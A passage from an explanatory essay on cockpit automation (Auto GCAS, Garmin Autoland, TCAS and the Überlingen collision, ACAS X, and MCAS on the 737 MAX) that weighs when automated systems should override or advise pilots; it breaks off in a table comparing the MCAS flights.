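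By then, nearly every pilot who can pull up has done so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pilot fails to recover from one dive in 100,000. If 1% of healthy pilots dived until only three seconds were left, a system that acted then would make about 1,000 needless recoveries for each necessary one. If only one healthy pilot in a million went below 0.8 seconds, a system that acted there would make ten necessary recoveries for each needless one. Waiting can make a detector much more accurate because a pilot's failure to act is evidence that the pilot is unable to.

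Skoog lists three requirements in order of priority: the system must do no harm, must not impede the pilot's mission, and must prevent collisions. Doing no harm means taking control only when this is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. This order makes sense because an F-16 is almost always flown by a pilot who is fit to fly it, and an automatic pitch command based on false data could crash a sound aircraft. It also means accepting that the system will fail to prevent some collisions, because it should do nothing when its self-checks show that its data is unreliable, even though the pilot may need it.

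LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, distinguish nuisance activations from harmful ones. A nuisance is an unnecessary recovery that the pilot can safely leave alone, while one that could become dangerous unless the pilot steps in counts as a safety failure. Because nuisances do little harm, the threshold rule would normally justify acting on weak evidence. The designers still made the system wait for strong evidence, partly because frequent nuisances lead pilots to switch a system off and lose its protection. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that freedom from nuisance activations was among the main factors in test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, along with recoveries that resembled what the pilots would have done themselves.

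Waiting leaves little height to absorb errors. In the 60-degree dive in the table, a quarter of a second corresponds to only 54 metres of height. The designers therefore had to measure the errors from the navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot, and allow for them in the prediction.

Testers approached this limit cautiously. The plan Skoog describes had crews aim an F-16 at a mountain peak, first with at least four seconds of reaction time to spare, then with three, two and 1.5. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. If the testers kept to this plan, the evidence for acting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare came from simulation and then from service.

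### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm repeated those figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. An undated count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

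Counting an incident as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and organizations do not always agree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system that acts at a minimum altitude the pilot chooses. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves. Lockheed Martin, following a separate Defense Department review, counted only one, in which a disoriented pilot had rolled past the vertical and was diving at about 600 mph.

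In one of the disputed cases, the system never took control. A pilot over the Gulf of Mexico heard the warning at 1,540 feet and recovered by hand after losing only another 110 feet. The Safety Center called it a save because the pilot had been unaware of the descent and would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. That is reasonable, but it credits the automatic system with a recovery that an ordinary warning could have prompted.

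The system has also failed to prevent some crashes, and others involved aircraft that did not have it. Two F-16 pilots died in late 2014, when the Air Force had just begun to install it. In South Korea in 2023, an F-16 partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS were among the systems that failed within the next 30 seconds. Another F-16 crashed off South Korea that December after its combined GPS and inertial unit failed in bad weather, according to the Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. Auto GCAS relies on the same kind of position data, so it probably could not have helped.

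A fatal crash in Michigan in December 2020 may belong with these cases. The pilot had lost GPS tracking and was realigning the navigation system in flight when he entered cloud at night and became disoriented. Air Combat Command (2021) estimated that the aircraft reached a vertical dive and a speed of 600 knots. It belonged to the Air National Guard, whose older F-16s weren't due to get Auto GCAS until that year, so it may not have had the system.

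Failures of this kind are worse than their number suggests. A pilot who loses the navigation display in cloud is more likely to become disoriented, and the same fault can disable the system meant to recover the aircraft if that happens. The Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of the type it was designed for, but these accidents are a reason to ask how faults that affect both the pilot and the system were counted in that estimate.

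### An unconscious pilot in a dive

When the pilot is unconscious, it is unusually easy to work out what would have happened without the automated system. The aircraft is heading for the ground, and its path over the next few seconds can be predicted from its speed and attitude because nobody will intervene.

Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one such case, in which a trainee from an allied country fainted in an F-16 and the system pulled the aircraft up. It acted at about 2,600 feet, almost exactly the height needed to recover from the 60-degree dive in the table. If less than a second remained, as the design intends, a pilot who woke a moment later would have had no time to work out what was happening. Two more pilots fainted over the Nevada test range in 2020. According to Popular Science, both came round during the automatic pull-up and helped with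 it, so they might have woken in time to recover without the system.

The inference is weaker for a pilot who is awake but distracted or disoriented, because that pilot might have looked up just in time. But the doubt is about only a fraction of a second, whereas at Vancouver the alternative to stopping was an entire flight with an unknown fault.

For an unconscious pilot, the comparison between human and machine is also trivial. The machine only has to do better than nobody.

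### From fighters to small aircraft

Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy plans to fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. Small civil aircraft are harder to protect because certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. A gentler pull-up has to start earlier, when a healthy pilot is more likely to still intend to recover manually.

LeClair and colleagues, some of whom had tested the fighter system, tried a version of it on a small aircraft in 53 flights. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations. The flights also suggested that the system could avoid terrain with a gentler pull-up than engineers had expected if it could choose among several escape paths. But the tests exposed critical deficiencies in the software, and the 61 flight hours are far too few to measure how often a rare fault would cause harm.

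Automation may also erode pilots' skills. In November 2026, a US safety committee for private and business flying warned that over-reliance on autopilots and declining practice at flying by hand can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). Auto GCAS itself does little to erode those skills, because it never activates when a pilot flies normally.

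### How Autoland takes over

Garmin designed Autoland mainly for aircraft with a single pilot and passengers who may not know how to fly. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does not touch the controls for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure.

The system then selects an airport it can reach safely, based on distance, fuel, weather, terrain and runway length. It flies there, broadcasts the planned landing on the emergency frequency and the airport's frequency, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot can cancel the automatic landing by disconnecting the autopilot.

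Autoland can start much earlier than Auto GCAS because a fit pilot usually has many minutes to cancel it. Starting early is also safer after a loss of cabin pressure, because lack of oxygen dulls judgment before it causes unconsciousness, so a pilot may feel well while becoming unfit to fly.

### Colorado, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. It was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the fullest account, much of it from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation.

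The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Because the cabin pressure had fallen too far, the emergency descent system and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. A synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and predicted a landing in 19 minutes. Another pilot in the area heard a man report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. The man made only a couple of calls.

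The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The King Air flew a wide circle southeast of the airport, lined up and landed safely. The FAA put the landing at about 2:20 p.m., according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

KOAA's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated tech* (2025) reported that the pilot had been incapacitated. The operator denied this and blamed the automated broadcasts for the mistake. Its chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots had chosen to leave the system engaged while they monitored it and remained ready to take over. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. He also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency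 systems.

The pilots had good reason to leave the system on. If one of the masks had leaked, the pilot wearing it might have been the last to notice. The system could fly the approach while they watched for errors and looked after themselves, and they could reverse the decision until shortly before landing, whereas a crew near V1 cannot reverse theirs.

But the all-or-nothing design gave the pilots poor choices, because they apparently could not correct the message that they were incapacitated while keeping the automatic system flying the plane. A better design might let a pilot confirm being awake, talk to the tower and change the destination airport without losing the rest of the automation.

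Two conscious pilots with oxygen could probably have descended and landed by themselves, so the landing does not show that Autoland flew better than they would have. LeClair and colleagues treat Autoland as a precedent for accepting less redundancy in an emergency system, reasoning that a catastrophe is likely if the system does nothing. That reasoning is much stronger for a passenger alone in the cabin than for this crew.

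*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported in October that this was still the only recorded Autoland activation in a real emergency. A system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of the same result, so confidence in Autoland has to rest on its testing and certification.

### Emergencies with two dangerous options

Auto GCAS recovers a diving F-16 by rolling it level and pulling up. The response is the same whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixated on a target, so the system does not need to identify the cause. If the recovery was unnecessary, the pilot usually loses only an attack run or a training manoeuvre.

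A rejected takeoff is different because a needless stop can destroy the aircraft. Waiting also provides less information than it does in a dive, where each moment without a pull-up makes it more likely that the pilot cannot act. On the runway, a pilot unaware of a fault behaves just like a pilot in a sound aircraft, and the chance to stop disappears while the computer waits. At Ypsilanti, a computer that had only the crew's evidence and waited until V1 to decide would have let the takeoff continue.

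The standard response can also fail in the air when there is a second danger. A pull-up could carry an F-16 into another aircraft, so Burns's team gave a companion air-collision avoidance system nine manoeuvres to choose from. The team then had to decide which system should have priority when their commands conflicted. A heavily loaded C-130 transport may not be able to climb over the mountain ahead. Burns suggested that it might have to turn away instead, which helps only if the terrain to the side is lower.

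## Collision warnings between aircraft

A diving F-16 has to avoid only the ground, which is fixed, but when two aircraft are about to collide, the safe course for each depends on what the other does. It hardly matters which one climbs, as long as the other doesn't. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which assigns a direction to each aircraft. TCAS is an advisory system. It issues an order to climb or descend, which the pilots of most aircraft have to carry out by hand.

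### How two aircraft agree on who climbs

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that answer air traffic control radar. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before the reply, and the reply contains the aircraft's altitude. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the program then extends both flight paths in a straight line and estimates how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If both the time and the distance are small, it alerts the crew.

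In the simplest case, the time left before two aircraft meet is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. Two aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have about 36 seconds. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, TCAS has two thresholds above 20,000 feet. With 48 seconds left, it announces "traffic, traffic", which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. With 35 seconds left, it orders a manoeuvre.

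TCAS simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, then orders whichever leaves more room between the aircraft. It selects the gentlest rate that gives enough separation and sends the other aircraft's TCAS a message not to go the same way. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its order.

The simulated pilot waits five seconds, then pulls or pushes at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. This moves the aircraft about 710 feet vertically in 35 seconds. If both crews obey, the aircraft end up roughly 1,400 feet farther apart, and if one crew obeys while the other stays level, they still end up about 700 feet farther apart. The method can therefore tolerate a crew that does nothing, but it is much less able to tolerate one that does the opposite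 of what it is told.

### Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was on its way from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory:

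| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down; in the same second, TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
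| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down again |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |
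| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out too |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb because it was about 50 feet higher than the Boeing, which was very little basis for choosing one direction over the other. If the Boeing had been higher by the same amount, TCAS would presumably have instructed the Tupolev to descend, as the controller did.

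Either plan would have prevented the collision. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have missed each other safely if both crews had followed the first TCAS orders accurately. The controller's plan was late and broke the required separation, but the Tupolev would still have crossed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

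### Why the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller

The controller's instruction came seven seconds before the one from TCAS. The crew had been watching the other aircraft on their TCAS display for more than a minute and could see its lights, but were unsure what it would do. Then the controller, who had a radar screen, urgently told them to descend. BFU thought they would probably have followed TCAS if he had not spoken. By the time TCAS issued its instruction, they had begun to act on their decision to descend and would have had to abandon it to comply.

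The Tupolev crew's documents did not make clear whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order, but described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. The crew had attended a TCAS course but had not practised in a simulator equipped with the system. The Boeing's pilots had practised in one, but never with a scenario in which a controller contradicted TCAS.

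The crew may also not have realised that an order to climb normally meant the other crew had been ordered to descend. Only the two TCAS units had this decisive information. The controller did not know about either order because the aircraft had no automatic way to send them to the ground.

The controller's radar image was also out of date, because it refreshed every 12 seconds, whereas TCAS recalculates every second. When he told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, it had already started to descend. He also told them it was to their right when it was to their left, so the instructor looked for it on the wrong side.

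The investigators traced the late instruction to how the Zurich centre worked at night. A second controller had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was working at two screens on two radio frequencies, and an unexpected Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen. Technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert for maintenance. The alert would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning and tried eleven times to telephone him.

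Neither crew could have relied on looking out of the window. Another aircraft on a collision course stays in nearly the same place in the windscreen and looks like a point of light until the last few seconds, when it suddenly appears larger. At night a pilot can hardly judge its height or distance. The BFU accepted that the pilot makes the final decision in principle, but concluded that a pilot in this position has "no better basis for his decision" than TCAS.

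### A rule for conflicting orders

The same conflict had nearly caused a much worse disaster 17 months earlier. On January 31, 2001, near Yaizu in Japan, a controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant a DC-10. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended. The two aircraft, carrying more than 670 people, missed each other by little more than 100 metres after the 747 made a last-second dive that injured about 100 people on board.

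At the time of the Überlingen collision, ICAO, the UN aviation agency, told pilots to exercise their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS orders unless it was too dangerous to comply, whatever a controller told them before, during or after the order. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilot website Code7700, notes that ICAO has since given TCAS orders priority.

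The rule that pilots must obey TCAS makes collisions less likely by coordinating the two aircraft, even if TCAS does not always choose the better direction. Similarly, drivers are safer if they all keep to one side of the road, and it makes little difference which side. A pilot who disobeys because of a sound judgment about one aircraft can still cause a collision, because the other pilot is relying on the order being followed. On the runway, a captain who had good evidence that the aircraft could not fly was right to break the V1 rule. The exception to the TCAS rule has to be much narrower, because the pilot does not know what the other crew has been told.

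Such a rule also needs a fallback for when someone breaks it. The version of TCAS at Überlingen, 7.0, could reverse an order, but only if the aircraft had crossed in altitude and were then more than 100 feet apart vertically. It also had to wait nine seconds after the first order and reverse it at least four seconds before the collision. The designers set these limits to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots distrust the system. At Überlingen, both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, so the height difference stayed below 100 feet and TCAS kept issuing orders in the original directions.

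EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists this flaw as a contributing factor at both Yaizu and Überlingen. Engineers had developed a correction before the Überlingen collision. In EUROCONTROL's simulation of that collision, the corrected program reversed the order, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversal. Airlines were slow to install a corrected version. According to EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014), version 7.1 became compulsory in Europe for new aircraft in March 2012 and for all others in December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

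### How often pilots comply

How well a collision warning system works depends on whether pilots follow its commands. Amy Pritchett, the engineer who objects to framing the question as human versus machine, measured pilots' compliance in simulators for her doctorate at MIT. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes three experiments in which an aircraft landing on a neighbouring runway strays towards the subject's aircraft.

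In the first study, airline pilots received a TCAS order in about 380 encounters with other aircraft. In just over 40% of those, they did not reach the required climb or descent rate. Near misses were more common when they did not follow the order. Slow reactions only partly explain why pilots did not comply, because two thirds of them reacted within the five seconds that TCAS allows. Many turned away from the other aircraft and may have felt that they no longer needed to climb.

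The orders still had an effect. When pilots saw none, their own manoeuvres would have satisfied TCAS only 25% of the time. The 40% figure comes from a situation in which pilots are more likely to disobey. On parallel approaches the danger comes from the side, so pilots naturally turn away, but TCAS orders only climbs and descents. The researchers had also modified TCAS for the test. Pilots in cruise probably comply more often.

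Pilots liked displays that gave a clearer picture of the traffic, but when using them they followed the warning system's orders less often and had more near misses. The extra information seems to have made pilots more confident in their own judgment without improving that judgment.

The second experiment suggests why. Nineteen people, only two of them airline pilots, pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was straying towards them. They reacted when it came within about 1,350 feet sideways, however fast it was approaching. TCAS instead reacts to the time remaining. In 42% of cases with a fast intruder, the subjects reacted too late for any of the six available manoeuvres to work. The researchers had added indicators of the intruder's heading and projected path to draw attention to its speed, but these made no detectable difference.

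In the third experiment, Pritchett and Hansman tested whether people would follow an alert more closely if they could see the reason for it. The simpler of their two alerting rules triggered when the intruder entered a fixed strip between the two approach paths. The better but more complicated rule used the probability of collision, and its danger zone changed shape every second. Some displays showed the boundary that would trigger the alert.

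Drawing a boundary on the display brought people's reactions closer to the alerts based on the simple rule. The same happened with the better rule, but reactions varied so much that this could have been chance. When the display showed one rule and the alert used the other, reactions differed most from the alerts based on the better rule. The study had only 12 subjects, none of them airline crew, so the result is at most suggestive. If it holds, it would be a problem for designers, because the rule that protects best is also the hardest to draw on a screen.

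Pilots also disobeyed in real aircraft. In a 1993 survey that Pritchett and Hansman cite, pilots said they had intentionally not followed TCAS in 24.7% of the cases where it gave an order. Some may have had the other aircraft in sight and judged correctly that it was no threat. Both figures predate Überlingen and the rule that followed, so pilots probably disobey less often now. But the figures show that disobeying TCAS was not rare before the Tupolev crew did it.

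### Letting the autopilot obey

TCAS is not normally connected to the autopilot. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* describes one exception, a function on Airbus aircraft that responds to TCAS orders automatically. If the autopilot is on, it flies the climb or descent while the pilots supervise, and they can disconnect it.

Having the autopilot fly the TCAS order helps a pilot who intends to obey but is slow, startled or heavy-handed. An aircraft that responds at once starts the manoeuvre up to five seconds sooner than TCAS assumes a pilot will, which gains up to about 125 feet of height at the standard rate. The autopilot also holds the ordered rate, whereas a frightened pilot may exceed it and climb into a third aircraft. The autopilot flies the manoeuvre by default, so a pilot who disagrees has to act to prevent it.

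An automatic response to TCAS helps less when the crew has already committed to something else. The Tupolev's pilot switched off automatic height control to begin the descent in the same second that TCAS issued its instruction. With the autopilot off, the system could not have flown the manoeuvre itself, and the crew would have seen guidance they were free to ignore. An automatic response in one aircraft also cannot stop the pilot of another from turning the wrong way.

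If TCAS flew the aircraft instead of advising the pilot, it would also need better protection against its own faults. In 2002 an airliner had only one TCAS computer, and the rules allowed it to fly for up to ten days with the system out of order, which is reasonable for a device that only gives advice.

### ACAS X: putting a price on each mistake

TCAS contains many hand-written rules with settings that engineers adjusted over decades. It projects a single future path for each aircraft and a single response from pilots, so it performs poorly when they respond differently. It also alerts too often. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts come during normal, safe operations. About half of the alerts they recorded in the United States involved aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other. Alerts are also common when an aircraft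 is climbing to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS extends the climb in a straight line and predicts a collision because it has no information that the pilot is about to level off.

Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the rules with a calculation. The designers describe an encounter as a sequence of states, each of which includes the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds and the time left. For every state and every possible order, a model gives the probabilities of the states that could follow a second later, allowing for pilots who respond at once, late or not at all. The designers then assign penalties to events, with a very large one for a near collision, a small one for an alert, and further ones for strengthening or reversing an order.

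A computer prepares a table of the best actions in advance by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. It first calculates the best action one second before, then uses those results for two seconds before, and continues back in time. Mathematicians call the problem a Markov decision process and the method dynamic programming. With up to ten million states, the calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. Every second in flight, ACAS X estimates how likely each possible state is and uses the table to find the best action.

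A small example shows how this can differ from a fixed threshold. The numbers are invented. Suppose a near collision costs 1,000, a first order 5 and a reversal 15. The other aircraft is at the same height, and in a few seconds it will be above (40%), still level (20%) or below (40%). The system can wait, or it can order a climb now. Working backwards, it first finds the cheapest action in each later state:

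| Other aircraft a few seconds later | If the system waited | If it had already ordered a climb |
|---|---|---|
| Above | Order a descent: 5 + 0.1% × 1,000 = 6 | Reverse to a descent: 15 + 1% × 1,000 = 25 |
| Level | Order a climb: 5 + 2% × 1,000 = 25 | Keep climbing: 0.2% × 1,000 = 2 |
| Below | Order a climb: 5 + 0.1% × 1,000 = 6 | Keep climbing: 0 |

Waiting has an average penalty of 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.8. Ordering the climb now has a penalty of 5 for the alert plus an average of 10.4 afterwards, or 15.4. Waiting is better because an early order has a 40% chance of being in the wrong direction. If the aircraft were closer, so that a late order to a level aircraft failed 10% of the time instead of 2%, the average penalty for waiting would rise to 25.8, and the system should order the climb at once.

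The real table contains the same kind of delay. When the other aircraft is at almost the same height, ACAS X sometimes waits briefly before issuing an instruction, until it is clearer which way the two will drift. This surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. At Überlingen the height difference was 50 feet. A short wait might have shown that the Tupolev was starting to descend, in which case the natural instruction to the Boeing would have been to climb or stay level.

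The penalties are the F and M of the threshold rule, plus others for reversing an alert. Anyone can inspect them, which is an advantage over thousands of lines of rules written for reasons people have forgotten. But the design team set them more by tuning than by estimating what a life or a nuisance is worth. It ran the system, compared the rates of alerts and reversals with what experts wanted, adjusted the penalties and ran the system again.

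The model of the pilot matters as much as the penalties assigned to different outcomes. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that earlier versions of the method assumed pilots would respond to every alert in a fixed way, and that flying could become less safe when they didn't. A table that is optimal for obedient pilots can work badly when real pilots respond differently, so their version treats the pilot's response as uncertain.

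### What simulation and proof established

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared TCAS and ACAS X in simulated encounters based on radar data and models of US airspace. They measured the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near collisions that would occur with no system, there would be about 90 with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X, or a little over half as many.

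ACAS X did this with 40% fewer alerts. It gave 56% fewer in planned 500-foot crossings and 78% fewer in planned 1,000-foot crossings. A better model of what might happen next allowed it to reduce both misses and false alarms. This is much better than moving a threshold, which reduces one at the expense of the other.

On parallel approaches, however, ACAS X gave over a third more alerts than TCAS. The designers had not included this situation in the model, because it is dangerous only if someone makes a mistake. Nothing in the table indicated that an aircraft flying close alongside intended to stay there. A method that finds the best answer for its model can do worse than hand-written rules when the model leaves something out.

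The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. Lincoln Laboratory both designed and tested ACAS X, and adjusted it over six rounds using the same kinds of encounters on which it then reported results. The comparison also depends on how the simulated pilots behaved.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the motion of two aircraft as equations and used a proof-checking program to establish conditions under which an order from ACAS X keeps them apart. Unlike a simulation, the proof covers every encounter that fits its assumptions. But it assumes that the pilot obeys within a set time and with a set acceleration, and its basic form also assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying straight.

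When the researchers compared these conditions with an ACAS X table, they found states in which the order did not guarantee separation. Some of these may be defects, but others may be deliberate, since a system that minimises the average penalty for collisions and alerts will accept a small risk of collision to avoid many needless alerts. The researchers therefore showed exactly when an order is safe if the pilot follows it, but did not prove that ACAS X always gives such an order or that pilots will follow it.

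ICAO's rules have included ACAS X since November 2022, when *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* took effect. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists TCAS 7.1 and the airliner version of ACAS X as the systems mandated for operations in Europe. Aircraft with either system will share airspace for years, so ACAS X uses the same messages as TCAS to coordinate which aircraft climbs.

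### Why the orders stop near the ground

On January 29, 2025, a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport near Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The jet's TCAS had announced traffic about 20 seconds before the collision, but it gave no instruction to climb or descend because those instructions are disabled at that height.

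The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* lists limits on the instructions TCAS gives pilots. TCAS does not issue instructions to descend faster below 1,450 feet above the ground, or to descend at all below 1,100 feet. Warnings of terrain or wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) take priority over TCAS at any height and mute its spoken alerts. On an aircraft coming in to land, TCAS stops issuing all instructions below about 900 feet.

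The systems suppress descent orders near the ground because an aircraft descending from 1,100 feet at the standard 1,500 feet per minute would reach the ground in 44 seconds, or sooner if the pilot descended faster than ordered. The case for suppressing climb orders as well is less clear. Aircraft near a runway routinely pass close to each other on purpose, so most orders would be false alarms, and each would make a crew abandon a landing at low speed. Without descent orders, the systems also cannot send the two aircraft in opposite directions.

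The designers set the threshold rule because they judged that a false alarm does more harm near the ground and that an order prevents less. That may well be right on average, but over the Potomac an order to climb might have taken the jet clear of the helicopter. The helicopter did not have TCAS and could not have received a matching order, but if it had held its height, the jet's climb alone could have been enough.

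The jet's crew received only the announcement of traffic. Pilots learn not to manoeuvre on that alone, since they do not know which way is safe. The crew had to find the helicopter at night against the lights of a city. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they had the jet in sight, but they may have been looking at a different aircraft.

The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 and attributed the accident mainly to the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a landing path, and to heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. One of its many recommendations was that aircraft in busy airspace carry receivers for the GPS positions that other aircraft broadcast, with a traffic display and an audible alert. Most aircraft there must already broadcast their own positions, but they are not required to receive those of others. Kochenderfer and colleagues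 argued in 2012 that such broadcasts could bring collision protection to small aircraft that cannot carry TCAS.

A receiver of this kind could have warned both crews over the Potomac, and earlier than TCAS warned one of them. The crews would still have had to choose compatible evasive maneuvers on their own.

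## Automatic nose-down commands based on false data

A false TCAS order does no harm unless a pilot follows it, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the tail surfaces by itself. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one sensor gave false readings. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

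### The problem MCAS was added to correct

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and farther forward. When the wing meets the air at a high angle, called a high angle of attack, the engines tend to push the nose up. The FAA (2020) explains that this made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow when the aircraft was close to a stall or in a tight turn. Pilots rarely fly in these conditions, but those who do should feel growing resistance as they pull back on the column.

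Boeing supplied the resistance with software called MCAS. If the angle of attack passed a threshold while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so a full command took about nine seconds.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a faulty reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could interrupt a command with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS began another full command five seconds later from the stabiliser's new position. If a pilot undid only half a degree of the first command, the second would leave the stabiliser 4.5 degrees from its original position. After several rounds, the crew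 could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing tested a false activation in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise the movement, immediately trim against it and, if it continued, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

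The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance when it assumed pilots would respond within three seconds (quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). In that time the stabiliser moves only about 0.8 degrees. The tests also left out repeated activations.

Boeing's test also left out the false angle-of-attack reading that would cause the nose-down command. Such a reading sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. A crew with a failed sensor would already be dealing with several problems when the trim wheel began to turn, whereas Boeing's test pilots had only one abnormal event to identify. Like the simulator studies of rejected takeoffs, the test probably made pilots look quicker than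 they would be in service.

In terms of the threshold rule, Boeing treated the harm from a false alarm (F) as small because it assumed that a pilot would quickly correct the error. A small F can justify acting on one sensor, but if the pilot does not respond as assumed, F is the loss of the aircraft.

### Three flights with the same fault

| | Lion Air, October 28, 2018 | Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 |
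|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor read too high by | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| First automatic nose-down command | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
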